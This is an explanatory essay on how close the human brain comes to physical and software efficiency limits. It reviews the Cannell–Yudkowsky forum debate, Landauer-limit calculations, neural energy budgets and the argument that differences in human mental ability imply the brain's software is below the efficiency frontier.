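# How far human brains fall short of efficiency limits, and what differences in mental ability imply

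## The argument and the terms it needs

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, with little variation between healthy adults. Mental ability varies much more. Some adults prove new theorems or learn a fifth language, while others with the same schooling never get comfortable with fractions. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if two brains use the same energy and one does far more mental work, the ordinary brain must fall well short of what that energy allows. Since both brains consist of the same kinds of cell, they reason, the shortfall must lie in how the brain organises its work, or its "software". They conclude that a machine with better software could think better than people do on the same energy, or as well on less.

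AI forecasters care about this because software can be improved without the years and factories that better chips require. If software much better than the human brain's is possible, an AI system able to rewrite its own code might quickly gain a lot of ability on the chips it already has. If the brain's software is close to the best possible, such gains would be limited.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

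A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. Each neuron collects input from many others. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long, which travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the synapse, and learning consists largely of changes in that strength. Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or about 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron.

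The brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the calories a person burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues reviewed the measurements and concluded that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy during effortful, goal-directed tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

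Neurons are also slow. Jacob Cannell (2022), in his essay *Brain Efficiency*, puts their top firing rate at about 1,000 spikes a second and the fastest axon signals at 100 metres a second, both around a million times below the figures for computer chips. The average synapse handles a signal only about once every two seconds. Cannell treats each such event, a synaptic operation, as roughly equal to one multiplication, or at most a handful. On those figures 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses perform between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. (He also works with a brain of 10 watts, half the usual figure, which matters little in an argument about orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten.)

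Estimates of how many operations the brain performs are much less certain than estimates of how many watts it uses. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a report to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on how much computing power would match the brain. In his summary, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, he warned of "severe limits on our understanding of how the brain processes information".

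### Hardware, software and the frontier

Hardware efficiency is the number of elementary operations a physical system performs per joule of energy. Software efficiency is the amount of useful mental work the system does with a given number of those operations. The efficiency frontier is the best possible performance for a given amount of resources under stated constraints. A system below the frontier could do better with the same resources, while one on the frontier can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another.

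How efficient a brain looks depends on whether we count the brain's energy, the whole body's energy, or the price of the work. An example in the comments under *Brain Efficiency* has 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) running 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy. That is 100 times the 10 watts Cannell gives for a brain, but only 10 times what the whole human body draws. Employers pay workers 10,000 to 100,000 times the price of the energy their bodies use, so a buyer of mental work might not care about either ratio.

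Energy accounts also leave out the training of people who never become skilled enough. A commenter on the post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* pointed out that, for many tasks, training one person doesn't guarantee the skill needed, so many people must be trained to find the few who reach it. The commenter guessed that perhaps one person in a hundred could become as good an artist as Parti, an image-generating program. By that estimate, the energy needed to produce one skilled illustrator includes the energy used to train the other ninety-nine people.

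On an ordinary computer, hardware and software are easy to tell apart because the chip stays the same while the program changes. A brain has no such clear division. A synapse passes signals on, and its strength is part of the brain's memory and changes with use, so the same bit of tissue computes, stores and learns. A GPU keeps its connection strengths in separate memory and has to fetch them. Cannell calculated how much energy this would take for a network the size of a brain. Moving 10¹⁵ bits over about 3 centimetres takes almost 3 kilojoules, so a hundred passes a second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain leaves the strengths where they are and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which he estimates takes about 10,000 times less energy. One could credit that saving to the layout of the computation, which sounds like software, or to the physics of the synapse, which makes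 the layout possible.

Wiring raises the same difficulty. Communication uses four fifths of the human cortex's energy, according to Scientific American, so the pattern of connections largely determines how much energy the cortex needs. Yet Cannell classifies the geometry of the wiring under circuits and algorithms.

Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, reject the division between hardware and software for brains. Their paper is an opinion piece by engineering physicists and reports no experiment. It argues that algorithms succeed by exploiting whatever their physical medium does easily. The chess computer Deep Blue won with a method that suited its special-purpose chips and that few people would call brain-like. Artificial neural networks advanced rapidly once researchers saw how well GPUs multiply large matrices. A method that works well on neurons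 may therefore work badly on silicon, and a person's superior mental software might not carry over to a machine. Some of it plausibly would, since Laydevant and colleagues list ideas that suit both, such as learning by predicting the next input, and urge neuroscientists to look for more.

In a 2023 debate under the post *The Brain Is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* on LessWrong, an online forum, one participant offered a working test that does not depend on anatomy. By this test, software is whatever engineers could change in an AI system without making a new chip.

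| Component | In a brain | In a machine | Under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical substrate | Energy per spike, speed of axons | Energy per transistor switch, clock speed | Hardware |
| Architecture | Which regions exist and how they connect | Layers and connections of the network | Software |
| Learning rules | How synapses change with experience | Training method and its settings | Software |
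| Reward signals | Hunger, pain, praise | The reward function | Software |
| Learned content | What years of schooling leave in the synapses | The trained weights | Software |

The test applies to the machine counterpart of each component because the argument is about what machines could do. If applied literally to a living brain, it would classify every component as hardware, since they all consist of tissue.

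The word "software" covers both learned content and inherited design, which confused the forum debate. Cannell replied that human mind software "evolves at cultural speeds", meaning that learned content can change quickly because a society can teach its children better methods within a generation. The other participant agreed about learned content but objected that architecture, training settings and reward functions cannot change that fast in people. Cannell questioned this too, because he thought a brain learns much of its own architecture as its wiring develops. Better teaching is the remedy for a gap between two people in learned content, but no amount of teaching can close a gap in inherited design. An engineer could still close that second kind of gap in a machine.

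### Where the argument arose

*Brain Efficiency* was mainly about physics. Cannell listed six kinds of efficiency: energy, space, speed, the size and depth of circuits, the amount of data a learner needs, and software, which he defined as how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks. He explicitly left software out. A reader had suggested that planning or moral judgement might still use inefficient algorithms. Cannell agreed that this higher-level software evolved more recently and had a vastly larger space of designs to search, and he added a note saying the essay did not argue that it was near-optimal. But his categories are finer than those of the chip test. Engineers can change a network's circuits and the amount of data it needs without a new chip, so the essay covered part of what counts as software under that test.

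Cannell returned to the subject in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), an attack on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, and that its software reaches less than 1 percent of the theoretical maximum. Cannell rejected both claims. Most of the replies criticized his physics, particularly his focus on conventional computers, which give off heat whenever they erase information.

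In the comments under one of those replies, the argument moved from hardware to software. Cannell wrote that if evolution produced nearly optimal computing elements, this "implies by association that brain software is much more efficient" than Yudkowsky supposed, since the same process produced both. A commenter answered that stronger evidence overrides any such presumption: "simply the relatively large differences in human cognitive abilities". On this view, evolution's success with hardware is a reason to expect efficient software only until there is direct evidence about the software, which human variation provides. The commenter added that people differ much more in mental performance than in the energy efficiency of their brains, and that brain software therefore seems to be far from the relevant frontier.

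Cannell answered that people have led and learned from different lives, and that evolution favours variety within a population. He acknowledged that his case for efficient software was "softer and less quantitative" than his case for hardware, and rested it on his record of predicting that AI would advance through sheer scale. His presumption that the software is efficient is also hard to reconcile with what he had granted under the 2022 essay. If mental software is recent and evolution had far more designs to search through than it did for neurons, its success with neurons is weak evidence that it did equally well with reasoning. The two positions are consistent only if the earlier concession covers learned habits of thought and the presumption covers the brain's inherited design.

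Neither side developed the argument from human differences much beyond a few sentences in a thread. A prize contest for technical criticism of Cannell's claims drew more than a hundred comments, but it called for expertise in nanoelectronics, thermodynamics and neuroscience. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) names Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Steven Byrnes as the winners.

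### The argument in numbered premises

Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Energy use hardly differs between healthy adult brains.
2. Mental performance differs greatly between the same people.
3. The difference in performance comes from software, and not from hardware or experience.
4. So the typical brain lies below the efficiency frontier.
5. No trade-off that would also bind a machine explains the shortfall.

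Conclusion: machine software can beat human software.

A little algebra makes the first four steps exact. Let *W* be a brain's power in watts, *h* its operations per joule and *s* the useful work it gets from each operation. Its useful work per second is then

*P* = *W* × *h* × *s*.

If two people have the same *W* and *h*, the ratio of their performances equals the ratio of their software efficiencies. Suppose the best performer at some task does ten times as much useful work as the typical performer. The frontier for that task is at least as high as the best performer's output, so the typical brain reaches at most a tenth of it.

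Premise 1 guarantees only that *W* is equal. Two brains could each draw 20 watts while one performs more operations per joule, so premise 3 has to rule that out. The calculation also needs a performance scale with a true zero, so that "ten times as much" is meaningful. The commenter who raised the argument allowed that small differences in software might produce much larger differences in results, but thought the conclusion held either way. The conclusion holds if "useful work" means the results themselves. If "useful work" means something that produces the results, such as speed of reasoning, achievement could vary widely while *s* varies little, and the typical brain might be fairly close to the best one.

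Differences in experience need careful treatment in premise 3, because what a person has learned counts as software under the chip test. If the best performers only had better teachers, the typical brain has fallen short of what its own design permits, and a machine could benefit from the same lessons. That gain would be real but modest, and it would give no reason to think the design itself is poor. The stronger conclusion, that engineers could find a much better design than the human one, requires the difference to lie in architecture, learning rules or reward signals.

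The argument needs premise 5 because many different systems can lie on a frontier that involves several trade-offs. A brain that excels at mathematics might need a longer childhood or be weaker at something else, in which case it and an ordinary brain could both lie on the frontier. Some of these trade-offs would not apply to a machine. For example, the width of the human pelvis limits how large a baby's brain can be at birth, but it doesn't limit the size of a data centre. A trade-off that follows from the mathematics of learning would apply to machines as much as to brains.

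Even if all five premises hold, the best human performance gives only a lower bound on the frontier. All human brains are roughly the same size, are made of the same kinds of cells, and have one lifetime to train. The participant who proposed the chip test imagined a brain-like program with three times as many neurons as any human, able to hold a far richer thought in mind at once. Cannell expected no huge gains over the human brain's architecture and thought energy would be better spent running a smaller model faster. Human variation cannot settle that disagreement because no human falls in the range it concerns. The bound also applies to each task separately. The best mathematician and the best novelist are usually different people, and their records do not show that a single design could match both. Finally, the bound cannot show a gap wider than the spread between people, so supporting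 Yudkowsky's figure of less than 1 percent would require either a more than hundredfold difference between typical and best performers or evidence other than human differences.

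## How close the brain's hardware is to physical limits

Physics sets an upper limit on *h*, the number of operations a brain or a chip can perform per joule. Yudkowsky thought the brain was about half a million times below that limit, while Cannell thought it was within about a factor of ten. They largely agreed about what happens inside a neuron, but disagreed about the minimum energy needed to do what a neuron does, and therefore about how high the limit is.

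### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat a device must give off when it erases one bit of information. Suppose a memory cell is a box containing a single molecule, which represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. To erase the cell, the device has to leave the molecule in the left half wherever it started. The molecule then has half as much room, and its entropy falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. (Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many arrangements a system might be in.) Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least *k* ln 2. At temperature *T* they do so by absorbing heat of at least

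*E* = *kT* ln 2.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. That equals about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt.

Under this rule, arithmetic uses energy only because it usually discards information. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell by the forum writer DaemonicSigil, gives the example of adding two 32-bit numbers and discarding the originals. The inputs hold 64 bits and the sum holds about 32, so the addition erases about 32 bits, which takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

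Twenty watts is enough power for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at Landauer's minimum, which puts an upper bound on how much irreversible computing a brain can do. Physicists who spoke to Open Philanthropy doubted that the brain comes close to this bound. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and he expected it to be very far from the theoretical limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel said that the nerves that tell a leg to kick also use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, apparently because a nerve is a big system with many moving parts and needs redundancy. Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that bounding the brain's computation this way was a bit like using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American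 election. He still found the bound useful against people who claim to have no idea how much the brain computes.

### One operation, four yardsticks

If the brain uses 20 watts and performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second (the earlier count, rounded up), each operation uses between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. At the Landauer limit, that energy could erase 7 million to 70 million bits, so the brain uses about seven orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the minimum for erasing one bit.

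But a synaptic operation does more than erase one bit. In *Brain Efficiency* Cannell treats it as a multiplication with 8 bits of precision. He calculates that an analog device, which represents numbers by the size of a signal, needs about 10⁵ charge carriers to do this, at about 0.1 eV each. That raises the minimum to about 10⁴ eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and the same brain uses only 12 to 125 times that much energy per operation.

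The dispute produced two more energy estimates. DaemonicSigil put the minimum for an 8-bit digital multiplication at 0.32 eV. Cannell, by contrast, argued in a comment that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do everything a synapse does, with each transistor using about 10 eV once wiring is included.

| Yardstick | Energy (joules) | Brain's cost as a multiple, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | At 10¹⁴ operations a second |
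|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 7 million | 70 million |
| 8-bit digital multiplication | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 400,000 | 4 million |
| 8-bit analog multiplication | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 12 | 125 |
| Digital circuit doing all of a synapse's work | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.1 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 12 |

The last row of the table is an estimate of what one kind of machine would need. It can't be a physical minimum for the job, because the brain does better than that in one corner of the table. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million happens to fall in the second row, though he was thinking of ion pumping and gave no calculation for multiplication. Choosing between the rows requires examining each of Cannell's allowances.

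### Reliable switching

Cannell first allows for errors caused by heat. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a switch that uses only 0.02 eV gives the wrong result 49 percent of the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1 percent. Cannell takes about 1 eV as the energy for reliable digital logic, which raises the minimum about fiftyfold.

DaemonicSigil objected that this confuses the energy that holds a bit in place with the energy the device loses. A tall barrier between the two halves of Landauer's box keeps the molecule on its side. To erase the bit, a device can lower the barrier, push the molecule to the left and raise the barrier again. In principle, it can recover the energy stored in the barrier, much as a counterweight returns the energy used to lift it. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing. DaemonicSigil noted that Frank's equation comes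 from a passage where he temporarily assumes that all the stored energy turns to heat, and that he explains in the next section how a device could recover part of it.

Cannell replied that he had also relied on Landauer and on later studies of transistor limits, that conventional computers do lose all the stored energy, and that Frank's next section describes hypothetical reversible machines. DaemonicSigil worked through the mathematics and concluded that energy on the order of *kT* is enough to erase a bit reliably. DaemonicSigil's position is stronger as a claim about the laws of physics, though Cannell's fairly describes ordinary devices. The dispute matters little for the brain, because the brain runs at about 70 millivolts, where a single charge carrier errs at least 6 percent of the time. It gets its reliability by using many carriers at once.

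### Wiring

Sending signals along wires also takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Passing a bit from one tile to the next uses the energy of one switch. At 1 eV per tile, moving a bit takes about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per millimetre. At a tenth of the voltage, it takes about 10 femtojoules per millimetre. Measurements of real chip wires fall in this range.

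*Brain Efficiency* assumes that the brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its input), carrying on average 10 bits a second. On these figures, signalling takes 1 watt if it must be reliable and 0.1 watts if errors are tolerable. Cannell finds that estimates of the brain's actual signalling energy are within about a factor of ten of this, given the brain's wiring layout. He also cites Ralph Merkle, whose figure for the energy of a spike is only about twice the Landauer limit for each nanometre of axon.

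Moving a bit, however, does not require erasing it. DaemonicSigil imagined a hard drive full of data drifting through space. It carries the data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it in motion. Optical signals and superconducting wires come closer to this ideal than ordinary wires do. Cannell had considered both. He thinks optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that dominate a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electrons, and that superconductors are even less practical. DaemonicSigil answered that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell's objections concern what future inventors will find practical rather than a thermodynamic limit.

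The match with real chips is also weaker evidence than it looks. A chip sends a bit down an ordinary wire by charging the wire, which takes ½*CV*² of energy. A millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance *C* of roughly 0.2 picofarads, so at 1 volt this takes 100 femtojoules. This standard formula explains the measured value without any tiles or thermal noise. Cannell's model gives about the right answer for wires of this type, but the agreement is no reason to think that every possible wire must use as much energy.

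### Analog precision and all those ions

Most of the gap between the first and third rows of the table comes from the 10⁵ charge carriers. If a synapse represents a number by how many ions flow, the count varies randomly by about √*N* around an average of *N*, so the synapse can distinguish about √*N* levels. Eight bits means 256 levels, which takes 256², or about 65,000 ions. Cannell rounds this to 100,000. He estimates that synaptic computation across the whole brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, close to his figure for wiring.

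As support, *Brain Efficiency* notes that about this many ions cross the receiving membrane when a synapse transmits a signal. The choice of 8 bits is less well supported. Cannell cites research in which artificial networks needed 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that averaged about 5 bits. Each extra bit of precision requires four times as many ions. At 5 bits a synapse needs only about 1,000 ions, and the brain uses 800 to 8,000 times the minimum energy rather than 12 to 125 times. Cannell foresaw this objection and replied that synapses vary, and that the most precise ones account for most of the average minimum because they need so much more energy. This partly answers the objection, but if only one synapse in ten needs 8 bits, the average minimum is still about a tenth of what it would be if all of them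 did.

Yudkowsky objected that for each spike, a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across, and later takes them back up. Thousands of ions also flood through the membrane, and the cell pumps them out again using ATP, its fuel molecule. He said each of these steps is irreversible and asked how such a system could be within three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell answered that a synaptic operation does a fair amount of work, since it reads a stored connection strength, multiplies, passes on the result and adjusts the synapse. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained why the job needs a 10,000-fold redundancy of molecules. spxtr, a winner of the prize contest, later listed the exchange as an example of Cannell repeatedly failing to address a point.

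The √*N* rule is a partial answer, because the redundancy makes an analog signal more precise. But a computer doesn't have to represent a number by counting ions, since eight two-way switches can hold any number from 0 to 255. DaemonicSigil made this point about digital multiplication. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them at 0.02 eV each takes 0.32 eV. If the brain needs some randomness in its signals, the energy required would be even lower, because a device can gain energy by absorbing random bits from its surroundings.

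Cannell called this estimate nonsense because it leaves out the multiplier's design and internal wiring. He has a point, since sixteen erasures suffice only if the circuit discards no information along the way, which requires reversible logic. A textbook 8-bit multiplier has roughly 350 logic gates, and most of them lose information. At one erasure per gate, the total is about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, still more than a thousand times below Cannell's analog minimum. At his figure of 10 eV per switch, which includes wiring, the total is 3,500 eV, about a third of that minimum. Most of the disagreement about multiplication therefore comes from his allowances for reliability and wiring, which describe conventional devices.

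### Size, cooling and speed

*Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain's radius is at most 100 times larger than its synapses and wires require, and more likely 10 times. Cannell attributes part of the excess to cooling. By his figures, the brain gives off 10 watts through 0.01 square metres of surface, or 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as sunlight delivers to the ground. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which relates the heat a surface radiates to its temperature, a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to glow.

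Cannell's figure for the brain's surface area is too small, since a sphere with the brain's volume has about 0.05 square metres of surface, five times his figure. More importantly, the brain loses its heat mainly by conduction to the blood, and very little by radiation. A critic on the forum redid the calculation on that basis. If wiring uses all the energy, power falls in proportion to the radius *R* as the brain shrinks, because every wire gets shorter. The surface shrinks as *R*², so the heat passing through each square centimetre rises in proportion to 1/*R*. The temperature gradient steepens by the same factor because the heat has a shorter distance to travel. The two effects cancel, so the smaller brain gets no hotter. The critic was not confident that the gradient would scale this way.

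Cannell replied that he had used the radiation formula only to show how hot a surface would get without active cooling, and that the point wasn't central to his case. He added that shrinking the brain shortens the wires but doesn't reduce the energy used at synapses. If synapses account for most of the energy use, the conduction formula implies that the temperature difference between brain and blood grows as 1/*R*. That difference is now at most about 2.5 °C, so a brain a tenth as wide would run up to about 25 °C hotter than its blood. This would kill a person, but computer chips tolerate it easily. Cooling may well help explain the size of human brains without limiting machines in the same way.

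Cannell explains the brain's slowness along similar lines. Energy use rises with speed, so a brain-like machine that needs 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would need 10 kilowatts at a million. With only 10 watts, a designer can have a small, fast memory or an enormous, slow one. Cannell argues that the enormous one is better for a learner, which has to store what it has experienced. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime and that the synapses can hold up to about the same amount. This explains well why a brain with so little power is slow. But a reader of the essay pointed out that the brain's power was limited because calories were scarce, whereas running a 200-watt GPU at home costs next to nothing.

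### The kind of computer Cannell meant

Cannell answers most of these objections by saying that he meant conventional irreversible computers, which people know how to build and which include the brain. When pressed in the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation" and had sometimes forgotten the qualifier. He considers reversible computing too remote to matter because engineers don't agree that it is feasible in practice and, by his account, only Frank and some graduate students work on it.

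Cannell also denies that Yudkowsky had reversible machines in mind. In the passage that *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes, Yudkowsky compares the brain with ATP synthase, the protein that makes ATP, which he says may be close to 100 percent efficient. He attributes the brain's inefficiency to the thousands of ions it has to pump along each stretch of axon and dendrite. Cannell argues that the pumping would be irrelevant if Yudkowsky were comparing the brain with an exotic superconducting or optical computer. This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't justify using analog computation as the standard of comparison, because a conventional computer can also be digital.

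One commenter told Cannell that his strong claims about AI needed a limit on all computation, not just on conventional machines. Cannell disagreed, comparing himself to someone who calculates that an upcoming nuclear test won't set fire to the atmosphere and doesn't have to prove that no future technology ever could. The comparison is fair for a forecast about an AI system that improves itself within days on the chips it already has. It is less useful for a slower scenario in which AI systems design new hardware.

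### What neurons spend on a bit

One can also measure the energy neurons use to transmit information without deciding what counts as an operation. In *The metabolic cost of neural information*, Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998) did this for blowfly retinal cells, which transmit known amounts of information. They estimated that a chemical synapse uses about 10⁴ ATP molecules to transmit one bit, while the electrical signals in a whole cell, or a code made of spikes, use 10⁶ to 10⁷. An ATP molecule yields roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so these estimates range from about 300,000 to 300 million times the Landauer limit. This is consistent with what Wolpert and Riedel expected.

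The study also suggests why the brain uses noisy, unreliable synapses. If a signal carried by *N* ions can distinguish √*N* levels, it conveys about ½ log₂ *N* bits. Going from a thousand ions to a million therefore doubles the information, from about 5 bits to 10, but takes a thousand times as much energy. Sending information through many weak channels thus takes less energy per bit than sending it through one strong channel, as Laughlin and colleagues concluded.

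Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used rodent data to estimate that 47 percent of signalling energy goes to spikes, 34 percent to currents through receptors on the receiving neuron, 13 percent to keeping resting neurons charged and 3 percent to recycling the neurotransmitter glutamate. The share for spikes turned out to be too high. Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, found that spikes in one type of rat axon used only about 1.3 times the theoretical minimum for charging the membrane, whereas earlier estimates, based on the squid's giant axon, had assumed about four times. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) revised the budget for the cerebral cortex in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, cutting the share for spikes to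 21 percent and raising the share for receptor currents to 50 percent.

In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the energy differently. They estimated that computation, which they define as a neuron's combining of its inputs, uses 0.1 watts across the whole cortex, while communication, meaning spikes and the release of neurotransmitter, uses 3.5 watts. Such a small figure for computation is hard to reconcile with a budget that gives receptor currents half the signalling energy, so the split by function is much less certain than the brain's total of 20 watts. Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the minimum possible energy.

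Some parts of the system nonetheless look finely tuned. *Energy-efficient information transfer by visual pathway synapses* (Harris, Jolivet, Engl and Attwell, 2015) studied the synapse that passes signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. In slices of brain tissue, the researchers changed the size of the current that each incoming spike produced. Larger currents carried more information, but the natural size carried the most information per unit of energy. A synapse can therefore be tuned as well as its membranes, pumps and ion channels allow and still use many thousands of times more energy than Landauer's minimum. Cannell said much the same to Yudkowsky, that synapses are efficient in the sense of making a good trade-off. This weaker claim has better support than Cannell's comparisons with thermodynamics.

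### A brain at 1.26 times the limit

One recent preprint puts the brain almost exactly at the Landauer limit. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, credit it with 6.24 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOPs) a second, at least 6,000 times Cannell's count. They assume that each operation erases 128 bits, so the minimum power is

6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × 3 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.4 watts.

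They take the brain's actual power for computing and communication as about 3 watts, which is 1.26 times the minimum.

The result depends on the number of operations, which Ma and Guo derive from an estimate of the brain's memory. They assume that neurons store information in the exact timing of spikes, down to the Planck time of 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the shortest interval with a clear meaning in physics. A millisecond contains about 10⁴⁰ such intervals, so the timing of one spike within a millisecond could carry about 134 bits. If neurons could distinguish spike times only to the nearest microsecond, it would carry about 10 bits. Ma and Guo also assume that groups of neurons nest inside larger groups in four layers, which multiplies the memory. Without the nesting, their own conservative estimate of the memory is about 900 times smaller, and the same formula would then place the brain more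 than 1,000 times above the limit.

No experiment has shown that neurons use the Planck time, and a spike lasts about a millisecond. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second instead of 6.24 × 10¹⁸, the same calculation puts its energy use 8,000 to 80,000 times above the minimum. Ma and Guo treat the close match with Landauer's limit as support for their model of the brain. The match would be stronger support if they had measured the number of operations independently.

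A calculation like this can give almost any answer, because both the bits and the joules depend on what one counts. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, try to standardize it by proposing two measures, both in bits per joule. The first, for learning, is how much new information a system stores about the structure of its surroundings. The second, for control, is how much its actions influence what its sensors later register. Anyone who reports such a figure should state where the boundary around the system lies, whether idle power counts, how finely the instruments measure, how long the test lasts and how the bits were estimated.

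A computation's measured energy use depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. For example, reversible logic can copy any number of bits into a memory that has already been cleared, and if it works slowly enough it gives off almost no heat. But clearing the memory used energy outside that boundary, and once that energy is included, Landauer's limit applies again. Brains raise the same difficulty. Depending on the boundary, the relevant power could be 20 watts for the whole organ, 3 watts for its signalling or 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex. That is a 200-fold range even before estimating how many operations the brain performs.

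Takahashi and Hayashi work through an example with two language models of different sizes, but don't apply their measures to a brain. In the example, the extra energy used to train the larger model improved prediction on a fixed body of text by about 0.1 bits per joule. Landauer's limit at room temperature corresponds to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. With a gap that large, the limit is of little use to an engineer, and Takahashi and Hayashi recommend using the measures mainly to compare systems under the same rules.

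### Efficient parts and efficient thinking

These figures all concern *h* and do not measure *s*, the useful work a brain gets from each operation. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit multiplications and a few additions, but someone doing it in their head may need half a minute, during which the brain performs at least 3 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations. Many of those operations serve sight, posture and everything else the brain is doing. Even so, this would not be a good way to multiply however little energy each synapse used. Cannell concedes in *Brain Efficiency* that for recently invented tasks like this the case against the brain's circuits is "quite strong".

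Cannell's best evidence for efficient circuits comes from vision. People can recognise a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second. Each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so the task takes only a dozen to a hundred steps, and Cannell doubts that any design could use many fewer. He also notes that artificial networks trained on natural images develop early layers much like those of the visual cortex. But vision has been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and a critic under DaemonicSigil's post complained that Cannell had no comparable argument about general reasoning.

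Another participant compared counting synaptic operations to counting collisions in a gas. Simulating the gas might take 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas is computing anything at that rate. The analogy goes too far, since synapses do process information, but it's true that nobody has shown how many of the brain's operations thinking requires. Cannell agreed that this was a question about software, which his argument about synapses didn't cover.

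Premise 3 of the argument from human differences has to rule out differences in hardware, and physical limits don't rule them out. They would if every brain had reached a hard limit, because nobody's neurons could then be much more efficient than anyone else's. But neurons use hundreds of thousands of times the Landauer minimum energy per bit, so physics leaves plenty of room for one person's neurons to do more per joule than another's. Finding out whether they do would take measurements on people.

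## How little brain energy use differs between people

Premise 1 of the argument from human differences compares the energy use of different people's brains. It is easily confused with the claim that one person's brain uses almost as much energy at rest as during hard thinking. Both claims concern *W*, the brain's power, but neither implies the other. For example, one person's brain could run at a steady 15 watts all day and another's at a steady 30. Useful work per joule, or *h* × *s*, is a separate quantity, which must vary if performance varies a lot while *W* hardly does.

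### Rest and effort in one brain

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier paper for the estimate that mental effort raises the brain's energy use by 5 percent. It doesn't pool the studies again, although Quanta Magazine presents the figure as the result of Jamadar's own analysis. Much of the underlying evidence comes from positron emission tomography (PET). Glucose is the brain's main fuel, and researchers inject a radioactive form of it that cells absorb but can't finish breaking down. It builds up in the most active tissue, where a scanner detects it. Researchers compare scans made during a task and at rest to measure how much extra glucose the task uses.

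*Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), a review of this evidence, puts the largest increase in a single region's activity at about 50 percent. Other regions often use less energy at the same time, especially the default mode network, which is most active when people let their minds wander. Only a few studies have reported glucose use for the whole brain, and their results range from no significant change to a rise of about 10 percent. The 5 percent figure is a reasonable summary of this limited evidence.

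Making a task harder seems to add little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues describe a study combining PET with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), in which most of the change came when people went from resting to doing an easy task. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* also examines the popular claim that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. In the laboratory, professional players did not use significantly more energy during a match than when sitting at rest.

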